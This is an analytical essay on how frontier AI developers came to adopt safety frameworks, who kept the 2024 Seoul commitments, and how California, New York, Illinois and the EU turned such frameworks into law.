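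### Why OpenAI avoided the name

In its October reply to the British government, OpenAI said it would not call its policy a responsible scaling policy because it wanted the policy to cover every route to greater capability. A model can become much more capable without a significant increase in scale, for example through better algorithms.

This is a fair objection to the word "scaling", but it differs little from what Anthropic had written. Anthropic timed its tests partly by effective compute, which already accounts for better algorithms, and OpenAI then used effective compute in its own framework. OpenAI may also have preferred not to advertise a competitor's label, although there is no direct evidence of that.

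OpenAI acknowledged the connection in the December text, where it recognised other organisations for contributing, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies", and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. It did not name Anthropic. But by October 2023 it had already felt the need to explain why its policy had a different name, so Anthropic and METR had evidently established the term that others had to distinguish their policies from.

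### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind published its framework in the week before the Seoul summit, where it planned to discuss the framework, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models*. The forum post *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* expressed hope that the company had rushed to publish something before the summit and would soon share something stronger. The summit probably affected the publication date, but it can't explain why the work began, since Google DeepMind had described an early version seven months before.

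By May 2024 Google DeepMind was setting "critical capability levels" for particular dangers instead of placing a whole model in a risk category (Google DeepMind, 2024). For each danger, staff worked out the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then identified the minimum abilities it would need. This produced seven levels, one for autonomy and two each for biological threats, cyber attacks and AI research. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. For AI research, a model might reach the first level by making algorithmic progress three times as fast, and the second by fully automating the research at a fraction of the cost of human labour.

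Google DeepMind planned "early warning evaluations", tests a model would pass before it reached a critical level. It also listed possible protections, from ordinary business security to systems in which even staff generally can't access a model's weights. The strictest level for deployment required high confidence that nobody could use the dangerous ability, and the company admitted that how to achieve this was still an open research problem.

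The first version of Google DeepMind's framework described dangerous abilities and possible protections, but left it to later work to decide which ability would require which protection. Anthropic had matched abilities to protections for ASL-3.

Google DeepMind's promise to stop was also weaker. If a model reached the warning threshold in early tests before the safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold, "or implement additional protocols", such as a more precise set of tests. It could therefore respond to a warning by testing again without stopping first, though the additional protocols still had to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate security.

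The rest of the text was similarly tentative. Google DeepMind called the framework exploratory and said only that it aimed to implement it by early 2025. It left the risk of a model acting against people, rather than being misused by them, as a possible addition. It was still considering whom to alert when a model passed a warning test, and how to involve independent reviewers. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that stronger safeguards might slow innovation and make useful abilities less widely available, so the company would weigh the overall benefits against the risks. One critic titled a forum post *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*.

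A company mainly concerned with its reputation might well publish a text like this, which names danger levels clearly but leaves a good deal of flexibility in the clauses that would be burdensome to follow. But caution could also explain the text. The company had said since October that the science was immature and that policies would need to change, and it believed that current models could not yet cause these harms. The text alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

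The text offers better evidence of where some of the design came from. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training on an existing model). It also aimed to set the thresholds for its warning tests low enough to leave a safety buffer between rounds. Anthropic had already used fourfold steps, a three-month interval and a safety buffer. Such a specific combination is unlikely to be a coincidence, so Google DeepMind probably drew on Anthropic's text or on the METR work behind it.

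### How much credit Anthropic deserves

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind gave Anthropic much public credit. In their announcement, Dragan and colleagues said that Google DeepMind was following the emerging approach of "Responsible Capability Scaling", a name close to the British government's term, and named no other developer. A later version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* linked to the British guidance, METR, Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's framework.

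OpenAI has since credited METR with the idea of responsible scaling policies. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May to explain how it meets the new laws in California and Europe, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its approach draws on industry best practice and on the proposal for these policies "first introduced by METR". OpenAI has a commercial reason to credit a non-profit instead of a competitor, but the attribution is also fair, because Anthropic had itself thanked METR's predecessor for the idea. OpenAI had worked with that group on GPT-4 before Anthropic's policy existed. The group tested for self-replication, which became one of the dangers in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

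Anthropic's claim is probably right in a modest form. By publishing first, Anthropic showed that a leading developer could make such promises in public, and it gave critics and officials a text to compare with its rivals' answers. This very likely made OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish sooner or in more detail than they otherwise would have. The stronger claim, that they would have published no framework without Anthropic, is much harder to defend, because both already had staff who wanted dangerous-capability tests, had made promises to the White House, and had to answer the British government that autumn.

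The clauses that OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied from Anthropic suggest somewhat different motives. OpenAI adopted limits that could block a profitable release, which is some evidence that it believed in them. Google DeepMind adopted the testing schedule more readily than the firm promise to stop. Neither adopted Anthropic's promise to budget for a pause. A dated draft from either company, written before 19 September 2023, would be better evidence of its motives than any of its later statements.

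## What did the Seoul commitments change, and who kept them?

On 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks, and so did Google, whose DeepMind lab had published one four days earlier. The other thirteen companies promised to write theirs by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

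### What the sixteen companies promised

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered commitments, the first five of which are about managing risk. Each company would assess its most advanced models before deploying them and, where appropriate, before and during training. It would set thresholds at which a severe risk "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It would also describe its safeguards for keeping risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights.

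If a model reached a threshold, the company would continue only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below that threshold. If no safeguard could achieve this, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It would also keep improving its methods for assessing and limiting risk.

In the last three commitments, the companies promised to assign staff and resources to the work, disclose how they were carrying it out, and explain what part outsiders played in checking it. They could withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. Each company was to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit.

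In the Seoul commitments, companies adopted the if-then structure that METR and Anthropic had proposed, but did not agree on a list of dangers, a set of risk levels or an interval between tests. They could define thresholds by a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how people would use the model, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had crossed them. The commitments therefore allowed, but did not require, the kind of numerical risk limit that Campos had criticised Anthropic for leaving out.

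The Seoul promise was stricter than METR's proposal in one respect, because it had no competitor clause. Each company promised to stop if it couldn't keep risk below its own threshold, regardless of what its rivals were doing. But the companies reserved the right to change their approach, provided they announced the change and gave reasons.

The forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* summarized the deal at the time: "Basically the companies commit to make responsible scaling policies." Its author thought this was close to the best promise available, short of everyone adopting one particular policy, but worried that hardly anyone read the existing frameworks or checked whether companies followed them. If people mostly noticed only whether a company had a safety plan, as the author believed, a company could get most of the credit by publishing almost anything.

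### Who arranged the promise, and who joined later

The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, credited the two host governments with having "secured" the commitments but did not name who wrote them. British officials are the most likely link to the earlier policies, since they had asked companies about "responsible capability scaling" the previous autumn. In the same release, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said her group was excited to see so many parties agree to set out red lines.

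The companies' statements suggest that they had different ideas of what they were signing. OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". A company already bound by a safety policy has a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want its rivals bound by one too. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, was pleased that the industry was focusing on "the most pressing concerns", in which he included misinformation, data security and bias. Anthropic had left most of those problems out of its policy. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the promises would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

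Developers' record before Seoul gave reason to doubt voluntary commitments. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test their models before release, but that three had yet to do so by late April 2024, according to Politico. When the magazine asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, the responsible government department replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

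The British government added more organisations to the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the update log of its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR counts four later signatories. Comparing METR's lists with the original sixteen suggests that these are the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax, the chipmaker NVIDIA, and Magic, a small American company that builds coding models.

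### Six frameworks in one month

In August 2024, the first edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed only the original three. An early 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, had eleven, including a draft from xAI. By December 2025, METR had twelve. The twenty signatories then stood as follows:

| Developer | Country | Joined | First framework |
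|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | May 2024 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI | US | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | UK/US | May 2024 | May 2024 |
| Naver | South Korea | May 2024 | Mid-2024 |
| Magic | US | Later | Mid-2024 |
| Meta | US | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| G42 | UAE | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Cohere | Canada | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| Microsoft | US | May 2024 | February 2025 |
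| Amazon | US | May 2024 | February 2025 |
| xAI | US | May 2024 | Draft February 2025, final August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | US | Later | By December 2025 |
| IBM | US | May 2024 | Only a summary of its existing AI governance |
| Samsung | South Korea | May 2024 | Only a framework for AI that runs on its devices |
| Inflection AI | US | May 2024 | None |
| Mistral AI | France | May 2024 | None |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | May 2024 | None |
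| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | China | May 2024 | None |
| 01.AI | China | Later | None |
| MiniMax | China | Later | None |

Six of the nine developers that followed the first three published their frameworks in the month of the deadline, if xAI's draft counts. Google DeepMind released a revised framework the same week that Meta released its first.

The bunching is consistent with reputational pressure, which should produce new frameworks around summits. It isn't strong evidence by itself, because people who fully intend to do something also tend to finish it just before the deadline. The same companies' earlier behaviour is more revealing. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft did not write detailed frameworks in 2023, despite Anthropic's example and the British government's request, but all three later published one in the same month, apparently because they had made a public promise with a date on it.

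This makes it unlikely that most of the February group acted mainly from a conviction that their own models were becoming dangerous. Six companies in three countries are unlikely to have reached that view in the same month. They may still have agreed with the idea once they had to think about it. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and illegally discriminatory outputs, which are close to the concerns Gomez had described in Seoul. Cohere seems to have written down its own convictions, which were about these harms rather than catastrophe.

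Of the companies that adopted a policy, Magic is the most likely to have had its own reasons. It published its policy months before the deadline and before the government added any names to the list, and few journalists would have noticed if it had published nothing. The promise also required fairly little of Magic at the time, because it committed to building detailed tests for dangerous abilities before deploying frontier coding models, and it had not yet deployed any.

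The late adopters borrowed a good deal from the early ones. METR compared extracts from the frameworks in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Microsoft rated each dangerous ability as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as OpenAI's original scorecard. Amazon's term "Critical Capability Thresholds" differs by one word from Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, worried about a model that could help someone with only introductory biology experience develop a weapon, and OpenAI had used an introductory biology course as its example of basic training.

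Some of the similarity between frameworks came from advisers. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about risk management, Siméon Campos, who had been one of the sharpest critics of responsible scaling policies in 2023, mentioned that his organisation, SaferAI, had co-written G42's framework (Campos 2025). METR has also written example frameworks and offers to help companies draft their own. A company could therefore meet the Seoul deadline by hiring or consulting people who had a view of the risks, without working out its own. DiMaggio and Powell would call this normative pressure, since the practice spread through a small group of specialists.

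### What counts as keeping the promise

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, two had published something METR did not accept as one, and six had published nothing. Among the original sixteen, the figures were ten, two and four. It is harder to say whether those that published kept their promise, because they had also committed to what the frameworks would contain.

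In the most demanding part of the Seoul text, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't control. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had both. Cohere had neither. METR recorded only whether such a clause existed, and a company could include one that would almost never apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also assessed twelve frameworks that month and put the median score at about 18%.

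No single motive explains why some companies published nothing. Inflection had hardly any frontier work left to govern, because Microsoft had hired two of its founders and most of its staff two months before the Seoul summit. Even so, its remaining co-founder, Reid Hoffman, said in the Seoul press release that the company looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" in Paris. IBM and Samsung had reputations to protect, but few people expected either to build the world's most dangerous model, so they probably faced little pressure to publish.

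The signatories had defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones, so a company behind the leaders could also have used the excuse that it had nothing to assess. That may explain a thin framework, but it doesn't explain a failure to publish, because all sixteen had undertaken to publish one, and Naver and Cohere did so without leading the field.

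Mistral's failure to publish a framework is the hardest to excuse, because it is Europe's best-known AI developer and had also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts regularly grade AI companies, still recorded no published framework from Mistral in July 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also reported that Mistral's leaders consistently play down these risks and sometimes dismiss them. If so, they had little conviction that a framework was needed, and the embarrassment of missing the deadline evidently did not bother them much.

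That index used evidence up to 3 June 2026 and also found that Zhipu had no framework. It graded nine companies and left out 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax and the Technology Innovation Institute. The figure of twelve is therefore firm only for the end of 2025, since any of those four could have raised it later by publishing a framework. Two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework.

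### xAI and the outside scorekeepers

The British and Korean governments had set up no procedure for checking the promises, so outsiders did it. The Midas Project (2025), a small watchdog group, published a report card nine days after the deadline. It judged that ten of the original sixteen signatories had failed to meet every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-minus. The grades are one group's opinions, but they gave journalists an easy way to compare companies.

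xAI shows what such a group can achieve. Musk had warned for years that AI could be catastrophic, and his company met the February deadline with an eight-page draft. According to Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, the draft applied only to unspecified future models "not currently in development", and it did not explain how xAI would choose and apply safeguards, which was a core part of what the company had signed. xAI said it would publish a revised version within three months, which meant by 10 May.

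xAI said nothing when the deadline passed. The Midas Project pointed this out, and TechCrunch and then Dataconomy reported it within days. Both Wiggers and Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, wrote that xAI had released the draft at the Seoul summit "in February", although the summit was held the previous May. This minor error suggests that few people were following these promises closely.

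In July, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the report on testing and safety that other leading developers normally publish with a new model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's own warnings. *Risk Governance* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) dates xAI's final framework to 20 August 2025, which is 102 days after xAI's own deadline and more than six months after the Seoul deadline.

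The bad press may well have pushed xAI to finish the document, but the company also had a legal reason to do so. It had signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and European duties for general-purpose models began to apply that same August. The timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

The final version did not satisfy the critics either. Its main rule for models that might deceive people allowed xAI to deploy a model that was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A critic at the site AI Lab Watch objected in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that this test has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. Public pressure had got xAI to publish a framework, but had much less effect on its contents.

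Reporters also held the leading companies to their summit promises. When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in the spring of 2025 without a safety report, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described this as an apparent violation of the company's promises at international summits. The companies had given their critics a standard to cite, which is roughly how Karnofsky thought a forcing function would work.

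Organizations tracking the commitments have trouble assessing anything beyond whether a document exists. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) recorded xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", based on the company's survey response. The following summer, xAI did not answer the survey, and the institute recorded implementation as still in progress. The November page also listed Zhipu as having published a framework. METR's December list and the institute's own July 2026 index both recorded none, so the earlier entry was probably a mistake or counted a document that METR would not have accepted.

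### Chinese developers

The British government highlighted that a Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed. Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in Seoul that developers had a crucial responsibility to make AI safe, and the company promised to define its risk thresholds with input from its home government where appropriate. On the summit's second day, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, but China did not join them, as Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* noted.

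None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, whereas twelve of the seventeen others had. The Chinese sample is small, and two of the three joined late. But the gap makes sense if companies kept the promise mainly to avoid embarrassment in front of Western journalists, officials and watchdogs, whose opinions matter less to a company that answers to the Chinese government.

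In December 2024 a Chinese government-backed industry alliance collected safety commitments from companies that included DeepSeek, which had not joined the Seoul agreement. The Carnegie Endowment published an article on how closely these commitments mirror the Seoul ones. The resemblance suggests that the drafters had the Seoul text in mind. The domestic version also let companies make similar promises to a Chinese body without appearing to follow a British initiative.

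The nearest Chinese equivalent to a company framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2025 by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Its "red lines" for intolerable risks correspond closely to the thresholds in the Seoul text, and its "yellow lines" for early warnings to the warning tests of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, had welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British press release. The laboratory has since applied the framework to existing models, most recently in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). That is more than several Western signatories have done with their own frameworks, but the laboratory can't require Zhipu or DeepSeek to follow it.

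China's government was also developing guidance. Its main cybersecurity standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and a second version on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a report in the state-run China Daily, described the change as a move from a fixed list of risks to managing risks throughout a system's life. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, interpreted it as a sign of growing concern about the abuse of open-source models and loss of human control over AI. Western frameworks cover similar dangers, but in China a state committee identified them and companies are expected to follow its guidance.

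The idea of thresholds for severe risk therefore probably reached China from abroad, through researchers and advisers who took part in the international discussion. How Chinese companies act on it depends more on their own government. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the grades of Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. They called relying entirely on government guidance "complete passivity" in the face of the most extreme risks.

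That verdict is a little harsh on Zhipu. Peng signed an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely, the only leader of the nine graded companies to do so. In August 2026, Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company with a safety framework would be expected to do something similar. But because Zhipu had never published its thresholds or the safeguards they would require, nobody outside the company could tell whether two weeks was enough.

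## Did developers adopt frameworks because they expected regulation?

Companies that ignored the Seoul deadline faced no penalty. Since then, the European Union and California have written safety frameworks into their rules for the largest developers, and New York and Illinois have approved similar laws. Developers may have expected these rules and written their frameworks to prevent, influence or prepare for them. Lawmakers may also have taken what the leading companies already did and made it compulsory. The dates rule out some versions of both explanations.

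| Date | Law or code | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| September–December 2023 | | Anthropic and OpenAI publish |
| February 2024 | California senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 | |
| May 2024 | | Google DeepMind publishes; sixteen companies make the Seoul commitments |
| September 2024 | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | |
| October 2024 | | Anthropic publishes version 2.0 |
| January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 | |
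| February 2025 | | Six developers publish around the Seoul deadline |
| April 2025 | | OpenAI publishes version 2 |
| July 2025 | The EU publishes its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Meta publishes version 1.1 |
| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models begin | xAI publishes its final framework |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Google DeepMind publishes version 3.0 |
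| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act | Anthropic publishes a separate legal framework |
| January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | |
| February 2026 | | Anthropic publishes version 3.0 |
| May 2026 | | OpenAI publishes a separate legal framework |
| By June 2026 | Illinois approves SB 315 | |
| August 2026 | The European Commission can enforce the duties | |
| January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect | |

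Anthropic and OpenAI had both published their frameworks before California had a bill. Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), and Google DeepMind's framework followed 100 days later. But OpenAI was already openly calling for governments to license powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. So neither of the first two frameworks was a response to a particular bill, but both companies had reason to expect some law.

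The developers that published frameworks in February 2025 are a better test. By then Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, Donald Trump had returned to the presidency with a deregulatory programme, and the California Assembly had not yet amended SB 53 to require developers to publish a framework. A developer that was writing one mainly because it feared American law had less reason to finish than a year earlier. But developers could expect European duties, because the EU had enacted its AI Act in 2024 and officials and outside experts were already circulating drafts of the Code. European law may therefore have added to the pressure on these companies, though the Seoul deadline explains much better why they published in February.

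Some later revisions came very close to legal dates. According to the version dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Meta revised its framework four days after the EU published the Code, and xAI finished its framework 18 days after the European duties began. Google DeepMind released its third version a week before Newsom signed SB 53. Google DeepMind's timing is probably a coincidence, because a framework takes longer than a week to revise and nobody yet knew whether Newsom would sign. A legal motive is more plausible for xAI, which had already missed its own deadline.

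### What the laws require of a framework

SB 53 applies in full to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. These include how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards follow from them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it handles danger from models that only its own staff use. The developer must review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days and explain why it was made. It may not mislead the public about whether it is following the framework.

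California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe much more broadly than Anthropic first did. The law covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

But the developer decides what to write under each of the ten headings. It has to describe how it defines its thresholds, but it can set them wherever it likes. None of the headings requires it to stop if its safeguards aren't ready. A company could publish a framework that never required it to pause and still comply, as long as it followed that framework.

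Only the state's Attorney General can sue over a breach, for at most $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the full law covers.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a framework. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. CSIS found that Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party evaluation, whereas developers in California and New York need only disclose whether they used a third-party evaluator.

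Signing the European Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its compulsory duties under the AI Act. The Commission can fine a company that breaches those duties up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories must set "clear and measurable thresholds" for how much of each risk is acceptable, according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025). They then decide whether to develop, release or use a model based on whether its risks are acceptable. They must also have adequate cybersecurity and take safety measures that keep risk acceptable throughout a model's life, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

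Karnofsky observed in February 2026 that requiring something like a responsible scaling policy was a substantial part of the most promising regulation, but that nobody had come close to passing a law that required specific ambitious safeguards or a pause. This is accurate for California and New York but needs some qualification for Europe, where a signatory that judges a risk unacceptable is not supposed to go ahead, which is effectively a commitment to pause. The company still proposes its own threshold, but a regulator with the power to fine it can ask why it chose that threshold. Nobody had that power over the original RSP.

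### How company practice became law

California's legislators openly drew on companies' existing safety frameworks when they wrote SB 53. In the bill's findings, they wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not every developer reported consistently or in enough detail. To reassure colleagues, the bill's sponsors argued in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025) that the duty to publish and follow a safety protocol was in line with promises companies had already made, and that the law would require little of large companies compared with what they were already doing. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund likewise describe company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the European rules.

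The provisions legislators removed from their bills are better evidence than their statements about those bills. SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, build in a way to shut it down and submit to outside audits. It would also have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee compliance. Newsom vetoed the bill, but he did not object to frameworks as such. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote in his veto message, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* quotes. He objected that the bill did not rest on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. He appointed a group of experts, who recommended transparency in June 2025, and Wiener rebuilt his bill around their report.

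None of the newer state bills that CSIS compared brought back the shutdown requirement. Wiener's bill, SB 53, gained a mandatory outside evaluation requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote, and New York's legislators removed theirs from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. Late amendments to SB 53, listed in the California Legislature's analysis, also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 votes to 7.

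Developers had mostly discussed outside audits as a future possibility, and no leading company had promised a shutdown switch like the one in SB 1047. The provisions that survived were those already in the companies' own documents. Karnofsky drew a similar lesson from his discussions with policymakers, who cared a great deal about whether a safety practice was feasible without slowing the industry. Illinois is an exception, and its law may be the start of a stricter round of laws.

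Lawmakers copied companies, at least in America, but the companies may still have planned this. Anthropic and METR had hoped from the start that law would draw on the policies, and an early template may have spared developers harsher rules. Developers could have adopted frameworks because they expected regulation, and those frameworks could then have shaped the law. For Anthropic, both are probably true.

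By the summer of 2025, wording was also passing from regulators back to companies. METR maintains an example framework that developers can adapt, and a version last updated that August (METR, 2025) drew primarily on the European Code and secondarily on METR's own survey of company policies. A developer that started from this template that autumn would have been copying European rules, whether or not it had European regulation in mind.

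### What companies did while the bills were live

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that SB 1047 split the industry's leaders. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate these risks. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported it. The loudest opponents were investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and technology trade groups, which warned that the bill's liability provisions would hurt small companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

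Most of the resistance to SB 53 was quieter. Transformer reported that opponents now made their case mainly in Wiener's office, complaining of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The Senate's list of opponents on 9 September 2025 had eight business groups, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, but no frontier developer by name. The list of supporters included several organisations that had been grading frameworks, among them the Midas Project, AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute.

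Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after its last amendments. It argued that the bill formalised what Anthropic and other leading developers already did, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as having similar policies (Anthropic, 2025). It also argued that without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. It criticised SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". These positions are consistent with Anthropic hoping that its own framework would become the template for regulation.

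Anthropic's record on supporting rules stricter than its own policy is mixed. It asked California to go beyond the bill by requiring more detail about tests and safeguards and by letting regulators update the rules. But Anthropic already published much of that detail, so complying would probably have taken it little extra work. Anthropic had also drafted an outline of a law and offered it to legislators. CSIS compared the outline with eight other texts and found that it was the only one with no security measures, such as protection for model weights. Security had been half of the safeguards in Anthropic's 2023 policy. The outline was weaker than Anthropic's own commitments, perhaps because Anthropic thought only a very light federal law could pass.

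OpenAI asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had signed the European Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, made the request in a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He argued that the Code already imposed requirements similar to those California was considering, and that state rules inconsistent with it would only burden American companies in their competition with China.

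Although there is a reasonable case for not making companies write the same document three times, the two alternatives in the letter were far from equal. A signatory of the Code has to set thresholds and act on them. The federal agreement Lehane had in mind was a commitment to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing models for abilities relevant to national security. Under his proposal, a developer could apparently have met California's requirements with such an agreement and never published a framework. California conceded much less. Its emergency services office may accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's own, but only for incident reporting and only if the federal standard is at least as strict.

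In Europe, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would sign the Code, and Google signed as well. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, especially the copyright terms.

Meta's refusal to sign doesn't exempt it from the Act, and it now has to show by some other means that it manages severe risks. Dislike of the copyright terms can't fully explain the refusal, because xAI rejected those terms and still accepted the safety chapter. Meta kept a framework that it could rewrite whenever it wanted but wouldn't sign one that others had negotiated. A company preparing to comply would have had little reason to do this, so expecting regulation is a poor explanation for Meta's framework, though a rather better one for xAI's.

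### When the legal text and the voluntary text part

Large developers in California must now adopt a framework, like the American cities whose states required civil service rules. Researchers can therefore no longer infer anything about a developer's motives from the fact that it has one, and have to look at what the company promises beyond the legal minimum.

SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. Before 2026, a company that broke an ambitious commitment risked embarrassment. Now it can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework, while a company that committed to less has broken no law. A cautious lawyer would advise a company to put in the legal document only what it is sure it can do.

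Anthropic has separated its voluntary commitments from its legal ones. On 19 December 2025 it became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Although it could have submitted its RSP, it wrote a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic explained that it would use the new framework for SB 53 and other regulation, while the RSP would remain its voluntary policy and reflect what it believed best practice should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the legal requirements.

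A charitable reading of this arrangement is that a voluntary policy that carries no legal risk can be more ambitious and easier to improve. But the arrangement also makes it easier to drop a commitment. In the same announcement, Anthropic praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments. About two months later, it removed the pause commitment from the RSP. It did so openly and gave its reasons, but if the RSP is not the company's framework under SB 53, the law did not apply to the change.

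Anthropic's compliance framework and its RSP already cover different dangers. The framework covers cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, all of which appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. According to Williams and Freund, the February 2026 RSP no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations. Anthropic thus kept the coverage the law requires and cut some of what it had offered voluntarily, which is consistent with the idea that developers adopted frameworks because they expected regulation. Williams and Freund suggest another explanation, that Anthropic may have concluded those risks were unlikely to reach catastrophic scale.

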